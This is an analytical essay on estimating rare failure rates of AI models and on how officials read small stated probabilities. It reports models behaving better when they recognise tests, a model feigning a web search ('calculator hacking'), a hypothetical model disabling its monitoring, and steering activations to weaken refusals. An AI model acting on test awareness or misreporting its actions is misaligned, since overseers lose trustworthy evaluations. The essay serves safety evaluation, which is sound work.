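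The two sets of results are compatible. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a given topic from the same prompt, so the test set and the simulated deployment were alike. Real users are much more varied, and attackers change their approach when it fails. The evidence also covers extrapolation across at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating across six.

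Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict failures on rare inputs if common inputs carry little information about those failures. They propose training the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. In a password-guarding game and a simple grid world, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The approach is attractive for a developer, but a regulator usually has to judge the model as it is.

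### Making failures common and correcting for it

The other approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. First they build an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and an AI judge marks each as harmful or not. Finally, they weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

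estimate = (1/k) × Σ [P(answer from original) / P(answer from unsafe version)] × h,

where k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

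Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. Importance sampling matched the results of this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

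However, the probability of failure on one query is a poor guide to the probability on another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance for one of its rewordings. An evaluator who reported the first figure as the model's failure rate on such questions would understate the rate for that rewording by a factor of about two million.

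The smallest of these estimates are also somewhat suspect because the brute-force check used 10,000 answers per query, too few to confirm a figure far below 1 in 10,000. The experiments covered single exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer, and the judge can make mistakes. The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

When a fault comes in degrees, such as answers that run on far too long, an evaluator without that access can estimate a small probability of failure as the product of several larger probabilities. She runs a set of prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the worst answers. She then varies those prompts to make a new set whose answers are all at least as bad as the mildest one she kept, and repeats the process until a fair number of answers cross the line that counts as failure. If she selects the worst tenth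 twice and 30% of the answers in the final set cross the line, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this technique to overlong answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they generate prompts with a mathematical recipe based on another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities, which they call "controlled reference measures", as rates in deployment. The technique also needs a score that rises gradually towards failure. A payment either reaches the right account or doesn't, so an evaluator would need an intermediate sign, such as the number of checks the model skipped.

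At still lower probabilities, the methods begin to fail. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on tiny models of one to four layers, for events with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for an input that triggers the event often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. A method that works on the model's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. They suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer the overestimate, while users who suffer from false alarms should prefer the less biased method. An official who receives an estimate of zero should ask whether the method could have found the failure.

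### Building a failure-enriched sample

With the same correction, a company can show an official what a rare failure looks like without misleading her about how often it happens. Suppose the company runs the payments model on a million test tasks and finds 100 failures by checking where the money went. It sends her ten randomly chosen failures and ten randomly chosen clean transcripts. Half of the transcripts she reads are failures, although the model failed on only 1 in 10,000 tasks.

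Each transcript's weight is the size of its group divided by the number shown from it. Every failure she reads therefore stands for 100/10 = 10 tasks, and every clean transcript for 999,900/10 = 99,990. The weighted share of failures is

(10 × 10) / (10 × 10 + 10 × 99,990) = 1 in 10,000.

She can do this calculation herself only if she has the group sizes, because twenty selected transcripts with ten failures don't by themselves show how often the failure occurs.

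In this example the company knew about every failure. More often, a company will have a filter that flags suspicious transcripts and misses some of the bad ones. Say the filter flags 1,000 of the million. Staff read 100 of those and find nine failures, which stand for 90. They also read 900 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts and find none. Scaling up both samples gives an estimate of 90 failures in a million, but finding none in 900 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.33% among the unflagged transcripts, or about 3,300 failures that the filter missed. A single failure among the unflagged transcripts they read would have stood for 1,110 and raised the estimate from 90 to 1,200.

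An enriched sample is useful for showing the failures that a company knows how to find, but it is weak evidence that there are no others. The stated rate should come with a range that allows for failures the filter might have missed, and in this case the range would be very wide.

A company can also make failures more common in the sample through its choice of test tasks. Kim and colleagues first draw versions of a maths problem uniformly. They note which names and numbers appear in the failures, draw those more often, and repeat. In the final calculation, they weight each failure by its probability under uniform drawing divided by its probability under the new scheme. They keep some uniform draws because a failure on an input that the new scheme rarely draws could otherwise receive an enormous weight. In the best case, the procedure needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling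 for the same precision. However, it only works once some failures have turned up, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where they saw too few.

Transcripts from a deliberately unsafe version of a model need more care. The weights of Angell and colleagues give a valid estimate of the failure rate, but the transcripts came from a model that the company won't deploy. The original model could have written the same words, perhaps once in a million attempts, so the official should know which model wrote the transcripts. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. If the model had access to real payment systems, for example, the company would need to simulate the bank during testing.

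### Whether test transcripts resemble real use

Any rate from a test applies to the inputs in that test. The upper limit of 0.5% for the 604 translations holds only for the study's mix of prompts and models. The official wants to know about the tasks that customers will bring, and a larger sample won't help her if its tasks differ from those.

OpenAI has tried to close this gap with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders counted how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates.

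Most predictions for three GPT-5-series models came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say they have since addressed what they think was the main cause. Sampling error was a minor problem by comparison, because the whole study included more than a million conversations.

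Williams and colleagues' audit for new kinds of misbehaviour was less sensitive than its sample size alone would suggest. The 3/p rule suggests that about 700,000 conversations should be enough to catch a failure with a rate of 0.0004%. They set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, seven times as high, because they assumed that their procedure would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. They say the method would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which is far below both rates, and suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling.

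Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 was thinking about whether it was being tested during the tests themselves, when no one had asked. But in tests of alignment, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

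If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a random sample of test transcripts will understate its failure rate in real use, however large the sample is. The 3/p rule then limits only the failure rate in tests. Simulated deployments reduce this problem, since the model's signs of suspicion in them were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real traffic. An outside evaluator can do something similar with public conversations, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues used a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

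Even with a perfectly representative set of transcripts, experts must still judge how likely the last steps towards a catastrophe are. Suppose an evaluator establishes that a model tries to disable its monitoring once in 10,000 tasks, give or take 10%. If experts think that between one in a thousand and one in a million such attempts would end in disaster, the probability of catastrophe per task is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion. Another million transcripts would make the estimated rate of attempts more precise but would not narrow the experts' thousandfold range.

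## Experiments on stated small probabilities

Suppose the evaluators' report on the payments model gives the official a single statement, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50 million loss. Psychologists have spent about fifty years studying how people respond to such statements. They have mostly used gambles and insurance, and mostly with probabilities much larger than 1 in 10,000.

### The weighting function

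Kahneman and Tversky sketched the general shape of prospect theory's decision weights in 1979, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied a formula. If a gamble has a probability p of a loss and otherwise costs nothing, the weight of the loss is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

The parameter δ controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If δ is 1, the two are equal. The median estimate for losses was 0.69, which produces these weights:

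| Stated probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the pattern to diminishing sensitivity. A change in probability affects people less the further it is from impossibility or certainty, so a rise from 0 to 10% affects them more than a rise from 30% to 40%.

In the 1992 version, the weights also depend on how bad an outcome is compared with the others. The worst outcome gets the weight w(p), and the next worst gets the increase in w when its probability is added to that of the worst. If a report lists a 1% chance of a $50 million loss and a separate 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the larger loss gets a weight of 4.0% and the smaller one gets w(2%) − w(1%), or about 2.3%. The theory therefore predicts that readers will overweight the most extreme entry in a table of harms more than a milder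 entry with the same probability.

The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley, who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts until a computer could work out what each gamble was worth to them. Only two of the 28 gambles on losses had a 1% chance of a loss. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the expected loss of $2. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the equivalent sure loss was $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss of $4. The 4% in the table doesn't show this difference, which is quite large.

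The students neither won nor lost real money on their choices. Tversky and Kahneman answer this objection with an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. These students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average. But that experiment involved prizes, and insurance experiments with real losses have given less consistent results.

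### Below 1%, some readers ignore the risk and others exaggerate it

The formula would give the official's 1 in 10,000 a weight about 17 times the probability itself. For very small p, the denominator is almost 1, so the weight is roughly p^0.69, which exceeds p by a factor of 1/p^0.31. That factor grows as the probability shrinks, reaching about 72 at one in a million.

No data support those figures. Tversky and Kahneman say the formula fits reasonably well between 5% and 95%, and the lowest probability they tested was 1%. Small errors in the parameter also matter far more below 1%. Using 0.61, their estimate for gains, would raise the weight at 1% from 4.0% to 5.5%, but it would raise the factor at one in a million from 72 to about 220. They also warn that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

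In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the four-cent expected loss. This split persisted when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds at 1%.

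An average can hide a split like this. If 60 of 100 officials ignore a risk and the other 40 act as if it were ten times as likely as it is, the group on average acts as if it were four times as likely, though no individual official does. The formula gives the same figure for a probability of 1%.

The split also appears when the stakes are higher and the probabilities smaller. In the insurance experiment in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters made the probability ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing, and those who paid offered more. An official who sees "somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" may therefore take the risk more seriously than one who sees "1 in 10,000", though nobody has tested this with AI risks.

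*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is hard to reconcile with the weighting function, which should make the unlikely loss seem especially worth insuring. The paper suggests that people may not protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that such a threshold might arise because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, and a sensible person may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. That effort can't fully explain why people ignore small risks, since many participants in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* paid nothing even when the experimenters gave them the exact probability.

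Companies can have thresholds too. According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), chemical firms before the 1984 Bhopal disaster thought such an accident so unlikely that they didn't consider it. The example is suggestive, but accounts of past disasters omit firms that ignored a small risk and had no disaster.

People who take a small risk seriously may largely ignore how small it is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the average was $241 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 for a risk of 1 in a million, so a tenfold difference in risk produced a fourfold difference in price. With a gruesome description of the cancer, the averages were $250 and $211. Some groups had as few as 13 students, so the exact ratios are unreliable.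 The paper also cites a study of electric shocks in which the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

Readers who ignore the risk and readers who dread it both make little use of the number. If the company improved its model until the chance of the $50 million loss fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the expected loss would drop from $5,000 to $50, but an official who ignored or dreaded the risk might not change her decision.

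Stating a risk over a longer period may make people less likely to neglect it. A 1% annual chance of a flood, for example, comes to 26% over 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, think this could lead more people to buy flood insurance, though they call it an open question whether the effect lasts. The method suits risks that recur, such as misdirected payments. It doesn't help with a risk that the company runs only once, and a risk of one in a million a year is still only 30 in a million over 30 years.

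### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Risk reports that use only words avoid these problems, but readers can interpret the same phrase as different probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has tried to solve this by assigning a probability range to each of its phrases. "Unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

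Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow the IPCC's definitions of its probability terms. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them sentences from the 2007 climate report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the report's writers had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the wording. One group had no guidance, while another could open the table of definitions at any time.

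For "very unlikely", 51% of the group without guidance and 52% of the group with the table gave a range entirely above 10%. Only 5% and 8%, respectively, gave a range entirely below 10%. Across all the phrases, the table helped somewhat, but readers in both groups shifted the probabilities towards the middle of the scale. Most also put at least one pair of phrases in the wrong order. This is a problem for a company that changes its rating from "very low" to "low", because the change informs readers only if they know which rating is higher.

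Some of the test sentences were hard to follow. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who missed the second negative would naturally choose a high number. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so the awkward wording probably doesn't explain the result. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, later reported a similar pull towards 50% among laypeople in 24 countries.

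Other groups in the 2009 experiment saw a numerical range beside each phrase, within the sentence. Budescu and colleagues found that this improved communication, and they recommend it over putting the ranges in a table elsewhere in the document. Including the range would also prevent confusion between institutions. American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, so they would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the IPCC would call it "unlikely".

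None of these vocabularies goes low enough for the official's purposes. The IPCC's phrase for the lowest probabilities covers everything below 1%, so it applies equally to a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in a million.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, describes experiments with wording closer to that of AI risk reports. In the first, 301 British residents read forecasts of climate events such as floods. On average, they took "the likelihood is low" to mean 18% and "there is a small probability" to mean 15%. If the official read "low" as 18%, she would put the expected loss from the payments model at $9 million instead of $5,000. She would probably choose a smaller number for an AI catastrophe than these readers chose for a flood, since people interpret such phrases differently depending on the event. How much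 smaller is unknown, and two officials may adjust by very different amounts.

The two phrases also direct readers' attention differently. When participants completed the sentence with a reason, 86% of those who saw "the likelihood is low" chose one for why the flood would not happen, compared with 43% for "there is a small probability" and 21% for "there is a small possibility". Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". But in one of their own experiments, with 802 people, the wording made no difference to how concerned readers felt.

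In that experiment, the numerical range 10–33%, like the phrase "a small probability," drew attention to the chance that the event would happen. A company that replaced "low" with a number might therefore make the risk more prominent as well as state it more precisely. If readers then became more alarmed, that would not prove that the number had misled them.

### Analysts, officers and managers

Students and online volunteers aren't regulators, but people who read about probabilities for a living can also disagree about what a probability phrase means. In the 1960s Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, worried that readers of intelligence reports were interpreting the same words differently. *If You Say Something Is “Likely”* (2018) describes the best-known version of an exercise in which about two dozen NATO officers translated probability phrases into numbers. The officers were used to reading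 intelligence reports, but their numbers for a single phrase could differ widely.

*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports experiments in which both intelligence analysts and laypeople were more accurate and consistent when they calculated with single numbers than with verbal probabilities, partly because people tend to calculate when they see a number and guess when they see a word. An official who has to combine several grades of "low" and "somewhat low", as in Anthropic's August report, is in the same position as the participants who were given words.

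In one of these experiments, participants who worked with a range such as ".70 to .80" did no better than those who worked with words. A range still shows how unsure the writers are, but an official who has to multiply the probability by a number of tasks or a sum of money will probably do better if the company's report also gives a single best estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman tested 156 money managers at a workshop with a pair of choices that depended on the next day's stock market. In the first, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that paid $25,000 or $75,000 but carried some chance of nothing. They then removed a $25,000 payment common to both options, which under expected utility theory should not affect anyone's preference. This time 77% preferred the option that could pay $75,000. The managers gave the same risk of getting nothing more weight when avoiding it made the payment certain.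 A regulator may similarly spend too much to reduce a risk from "very small" to "none". Tversky and Kahneman also mention a study of experienced oil executives, who showed the usual pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, although their gains and losses were hypothetical.

These findings are a reason not to assume that expertise removes the problem. They don't show how a financial or AI regulator reads a probability of one in a million, because the officers were judging words and the analysts were calculating with probabilities far from zero.

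### What happens when a report lists the pathways

Should a list such as Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways make a reader think a catastrophe more likely, or less? Psychologists have evidence for both.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts that a list will raise the judged probability. Under the theory, people judge a description of an event by how much support comes to mind for it, compared with the support for the alternative:

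judged probability = support for the event / (support for the event + support for the alternative).

A short description such as "the model causes a catastrophe" brings only some of the possible causes to mind. "Unpacking" it into a list of specific causes adds support from those the reader had overlooked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short description has a support of 1 and the alternative has 99, so the reader judges the probability to be 1%. If the list raises the support to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/102, or about 3%, even though the model is the same.

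Consistent with this prediction, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* that people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. The phrase "all causes" may not bring terrorism to mind. Sunstein and Zeckhauser prefer to attribute the result to the vivid images that the word "terrorism" evokes. The insurance prices are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

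Uma Karmarkar and her colleagues found that adding an unlikely pathway to an outcome can make the outcome seem less likely, even when it raises the actual chance. They call this the "unlikelihood effect" and tested it in seven primary and six supplementary experiments, which Neuroscience News summarizes. For example, when a reader is told that 27% of people carry at least one copy of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, the overall risk seems smaller to her if she is also told that 25% have one copy and 2% have two, even though the 27% is still on the page.

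One of their experiments helps to reconcile the two findings. All 390 participants read that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea bite that would cause a bacterial infection. A second group also saw a list of the types of flea that might bite them, and judged a bite more likely than the first group did, as support theory predicts. A third group saw the same list with the probability of a bite from each type, and judged a bite less likely than the first group did.

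Perhaps readers partly average the probabilities when they should add them. If eight separate pathways each have a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.8%. Adding a ninth pathway with a 0.01% chance raises the total to about 0.81% but lowers the average from 0.1% to 0.09%. A reader who relies partly on the average would feel safer after learning about the ninth pathway.

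Whether listing pathways makes a risk seem higher or lower therefore probably depends on whether each pathway comes with its own small probability. Anthropic's February table listed the pathways without likelihoods, so it should have made sabotage seem more likely to readers who had not thought of them, with less effect on specialists who already had a similar list in mind. If Anthropic had printed a tiny probability beside each pathway, the same list might have been reassuring. The effect of verbal grades is harder to predict, because readers might treat a column of "very low" entries like a column of small numbers, or they might skim over the grades and remember the scenarios.

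The evidence has two gaps. First, the published examples involve totals of 27% and 58%, and a reader who barely distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 may not react to the smaller figure at all. Second, Karmarkar and her colleagues measured how likely the outcome seemed, whereas support theory's insurance example concerns what people would pay. An official might think a catastrophe less likely after reading the list and still demand more safeguards, because she now knows what to guard against.

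### Denominators and comparison risks

A risk of 0.001% is the same as a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the second version makes readers more likely to picture the one person harmed. According to LitCharts' summary of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman connects this with denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the number of bad cases and pay too little attention to the total number of cases. By the same reasoning, "100 failures in a million tasks" could sound worse than "1 failure in 10,000". A company comparing two models should therefore use the same denominator for both.

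Most people also have no feeling for whether 1 in 10,000 is a lot. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) tested whether laypeople could tell which chemical plants were safer when given the chances of a serious accident and comparisons with other risks, such as deaths in car accidents. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, in particular comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk. A single unfamiliar number, or a single comparison, is probably not enough.

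How people judge a stated probability also depends on what they compare it with. *Context dependency in risky decision making* (Park, Windschitl and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which all participants learned that women had a 12% risk of a certain disease. Women seemed more vulnerable to participants who also read that the risk for men was 4% than to those who read that it was 20%. In the paper's own computer game, players took more chances with a hazard that exploded 33% of the time when the other hazard was more dangerous. The effect was about as strong whether players read the odds or learned them by watching.

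The company with the payments model could exploit this without writing anything false, by comparing its model only with human clerks. If clerks misdirect 1 payment in 1,000 and conventional banking software misdirects 1 in 1,000,000, the model's rate of 1 in 10,000 is a tenth of the clerks' rate but 100 times the software's. An official is more likely to judge the model's rate accurately after seeing both comparisons, with the same denominator and the same definition of a misdirected payment.

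## Experiments comparing stated odds with sampled outcomes

Since 2003, psychologists have measured the description–experience gap by giving two groups the same gamble. One group reads the odds, and the other has to discover them by drawing outcomes. The size of the gap depends on how people draw and on what they could choose instead of the gamble.

### Three ways to draw outcomes

Most of these experiments use what Hertwig and Erev call a "computerized money machine". A participant sees two unmarked buttons, each representing a gamble or a sure amount, and every click produces one outcome. In the free-sampling design, she clicks as often as she likes without winning or losing anything, then makes one choice that counts.

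In the other two designs, every click counts towards her earnings, and she often makes 100 or more. With partial feedback, she sees only what the button she pressed paid, so she has to choose between trying the less familiar button to learn more about it and pressing the one that has paid best so far. With full feedback, she also sees what the other button would have paid, so she learns about both whichever one she presses.

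Reading transcripts is most like free sampling, because the official sees outcomes without losing anything and then makes one decision. But if the company sends her a fixed stack of transcripts, she doesn't decide how many outcomes to see. Her task is then closer to a variant in which the experimenter sets the number of draws. This variant accounts for 21 of the 80 data sets that Wulff and colleagues collected for their 2018 meta-analysis.

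Someone reading a report on AI failures sees outcomes that someone else sampled. In *Sample decisions with description and experience*, Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) gave some participants a written record of draws, such as four outcomes of $0 and one of $12, instead of letting them draw. These participants gave small probabilities less weight than people who read the odds, but more weight than people who drew for themselves. A stack of transcripts takes longer to read than a tally and presents the outcomes one at a time, so its effect may be closer to that of drawing.

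Partial feedback is more like regulating a model after its release. The official will hear about the payments model's failures if she allows it, but she won't find out how it would have done if she blocks it. She gets something like full feedback if a neighbouring country allows the same model and publishes the results.

### A 10% chance of losing 32 points

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read the odds and half sampled outcomes freely. Each problem went to 25 students from each half. One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is slightly better.

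Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Of those who sampled, 72% did.

The outcomes that samplers happened to see made a large difference to their choices. Twelve of the 25 saw the loss less often than its true probability would predict. Those among them who drew from the gamble ten times or fewer never saw it at all. All 12 gambled, but only six of the other 13 did (46%), compared with 36% of those who read the odds. These groups are so small that the underlying rates could easily be the same, so most of the difference between samplers and readers in this problem may have come from students who had seen too few losses.

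When the choice was between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a sure gain of 3, 48% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. In both problems the samplers chose as if the rare outcome were less likely, which made them more willing to risk a rare loss but less willing to gamble on a rare win.

We can't tell from these percentages how strongly anyone misjudged the risk. If each point matters equally, a student should take the gamble whenever the chance of loss is below 3/32, or 9.4%. A student who treats the 10% chance as 9% and a student who treats it as zero both press the same button. The official faces a similar threshold if she has to approve or reject a deployment, so whether a distortion changes her decision depends on how close the case is as well as on the size of the distortion.

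### The size of the gap

Across the six problems, the two groups of students differed by 36 percentage points on average. Later studies found much smaller differences, partly because Hertwig and colleagues had picked problems in which giving rare events more or less weight would change the choice.

Wulff and colleagues obtained the raw data from most of the later free-sampling studies. Their 80 data sets contain 45,239 choices by 4,400 people who sampled, and 31,353 choices by 2,208 people who read the odds. They measured the gap in two ways, using only studies that included both groups and let people stop sampling when they liked:

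- The first measure is the share of people who choose the option that looks better if one underweights the rarest event. This share was 9.7 percentage points higher after sampling.
- The second is the share of choices that prospect theory predicts correctly, using the decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Since those weights exaggerate small probabilities, a lower share suggests less overweighting. It was 13.4 points lower after sampling.

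The gap was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets on the first measure and in 29 of 35 on the second. Wulff and colleagues found slight signs that studies with weak results were missing from the literature, but correcting for this did not change their conclusions.

The averages hide a large difference between problems that pair a gamble with a sure amount and problems that pair two gambles. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with the first measure before the slash and the second after it. The partial-feedback row comes from a smaller review that Wulff and colleagues added for comparison.

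| Design | Gamble or sure amount | Two gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | 19.7 / 20.1 | 2.1 / 7.5 |
| Partial feedback | 22.8 / 20.2 | 7.9 / 1.1 |

Only 28% of the free-sampling choices included a sure amount, and two recent studies supplied more than half of the choices between two gambles. The overall average of 10 to 13 points therefore depends heavily on which problems researchers used. For an official deciding about a particular model, the figures in the table are more useful than the average.

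The gap also grows as the event becomes rarer, at least when one option is a sure amount. Across both kinds of problem, Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5% or less.

People drew a median of 20 samples, and in 36% of trials they never saw one of the outcomes. When one option was a sure amount, the median fell to 14. People may stop this early partly because small samples make choices look easy. In the typical sample, the average payoffs of the two options differed by about 40%, while the true averages in the problems with stated odds typically differed by 19%. People who had missed an outcome picked the option with the better average in their sample 89% of the time, compared with 66% for people who had seen every outcome. An official who has read 20 clean transcripts may likewise find her decision easy because none of them showed the catastrophic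 failure that would have made it hard.

### When every outcome counts

Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2021), in *The description-experience gap*, focused on the feedback designs. They reviewed 31 publications with 5,009 participants, most of them in studies of undergraduates. The average gap was 0.58 standard deviations with feedback and 0.35 with sampling. As in the free-sampling studies, the gap was larger for rarer events and when one option was a sure amount.

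These averages are probably too high. For most comparisons, Viúdez and colleagues used the absolute size of each gap, so a chance difference in the wrong direction raised the average instead of lowering it. But they also ran an analysis that kept track of direction, and it showed the expected pattern. After feedback, people chose options with a rare bad outcome more often than people who read the odds did, and they chose options with a rare good outcome less often.

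They also found a smaller gap when researchers described the odds with frequencies, pie charts or other graphics (0.30 standard deviations) than when researchers stated probabilities (0.64). This might be a reason to write "1 in 10,000 tasks" in a report instead of "0.01%". However, only 20 of their 264 comparisons used anything other than stated probabilities, and those 20 were a mix of several formats.

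Much of the difference between the designs may come from the choice of problems rather than from feedback itself, since 86% of the partial-feedback choices that Wulff and colleagues reviewed included a sure amount. When they compared similar problems, with a sure amount and a fairly rare event, the gap was more than 20 points in both designs.

One experiment, however, gave the same four problems to everyone. *Description- versus experience-based choice* reports that 120 psychology students in Australia either read the odds or drew 100 outcomes under one of the three designs. Each problem paired a gamble with a sure amount. The share of choices that favoured the option that looks better if one underweights the rare event was:

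- 37.5% after reading the odds
- 51.9% after sampling
- 76.3% with partial feedback
- 75.0% with full feedback

This experiment is small, but it suggests that repeated choices with real consequences contribute to the underweighting of rare outcomes. The students who received feedback had seen the rare outcome about as often as its true probability implied, so missing it can't explain why they underweighted it. They may have fallen into the habit of pressing the same button.

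They may also have relied on only a few of their memories. Hertwig and Erev describe a contest to predict such choices. In the leading models of choice from experience, people recall about five past outcomes of each option and pick the option that did better. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, calculates that if an event occurs 5% of the time, most sets of 13 or fewer memories will leave it out. A regulator who has seen a model fail during a year of monitoring could therefore still act as if failures didn't happen, because the days they recall are ordinary ones.

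### Deploying or waiting

Wulff and colleagues call an option safe if it has exactly one possible outcome, even a bad one, such as a sure loss of 3 points or a fixed payment for a safeguard that removes a risk entirely. If the official must choose between a $5,000 safeguard and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 million, her problem has the same structure as the one the students faced, and problems of this kind produce the largest gap.

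Waiting is a safe option only if its consequences are known. A three-month delay that costs the company a predictable amount of revenue is close to safe in this sense. But if the clerks who would otherwise handle the payments also misdirect some of them, waiting carries a risk of rare losses too. With a more dangerous model, a delay might allow a less careful developer to release one first. In these last two cases the official is choosing between two gambles, and the experiments suggest that the format of the report would affect her choice much less than if waiting were safe.

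She could still be weighing the risks badly. With rare events on both sides, she may misjudge both, and the two errors may cancel. Some of the difference in the table is also an artefact of measurement. In 40% of the problems with two gambles, compared with 13% of those with a sure amount, overweighting and underweighting lead to the same choice, so these problems could not have revealed a gap.

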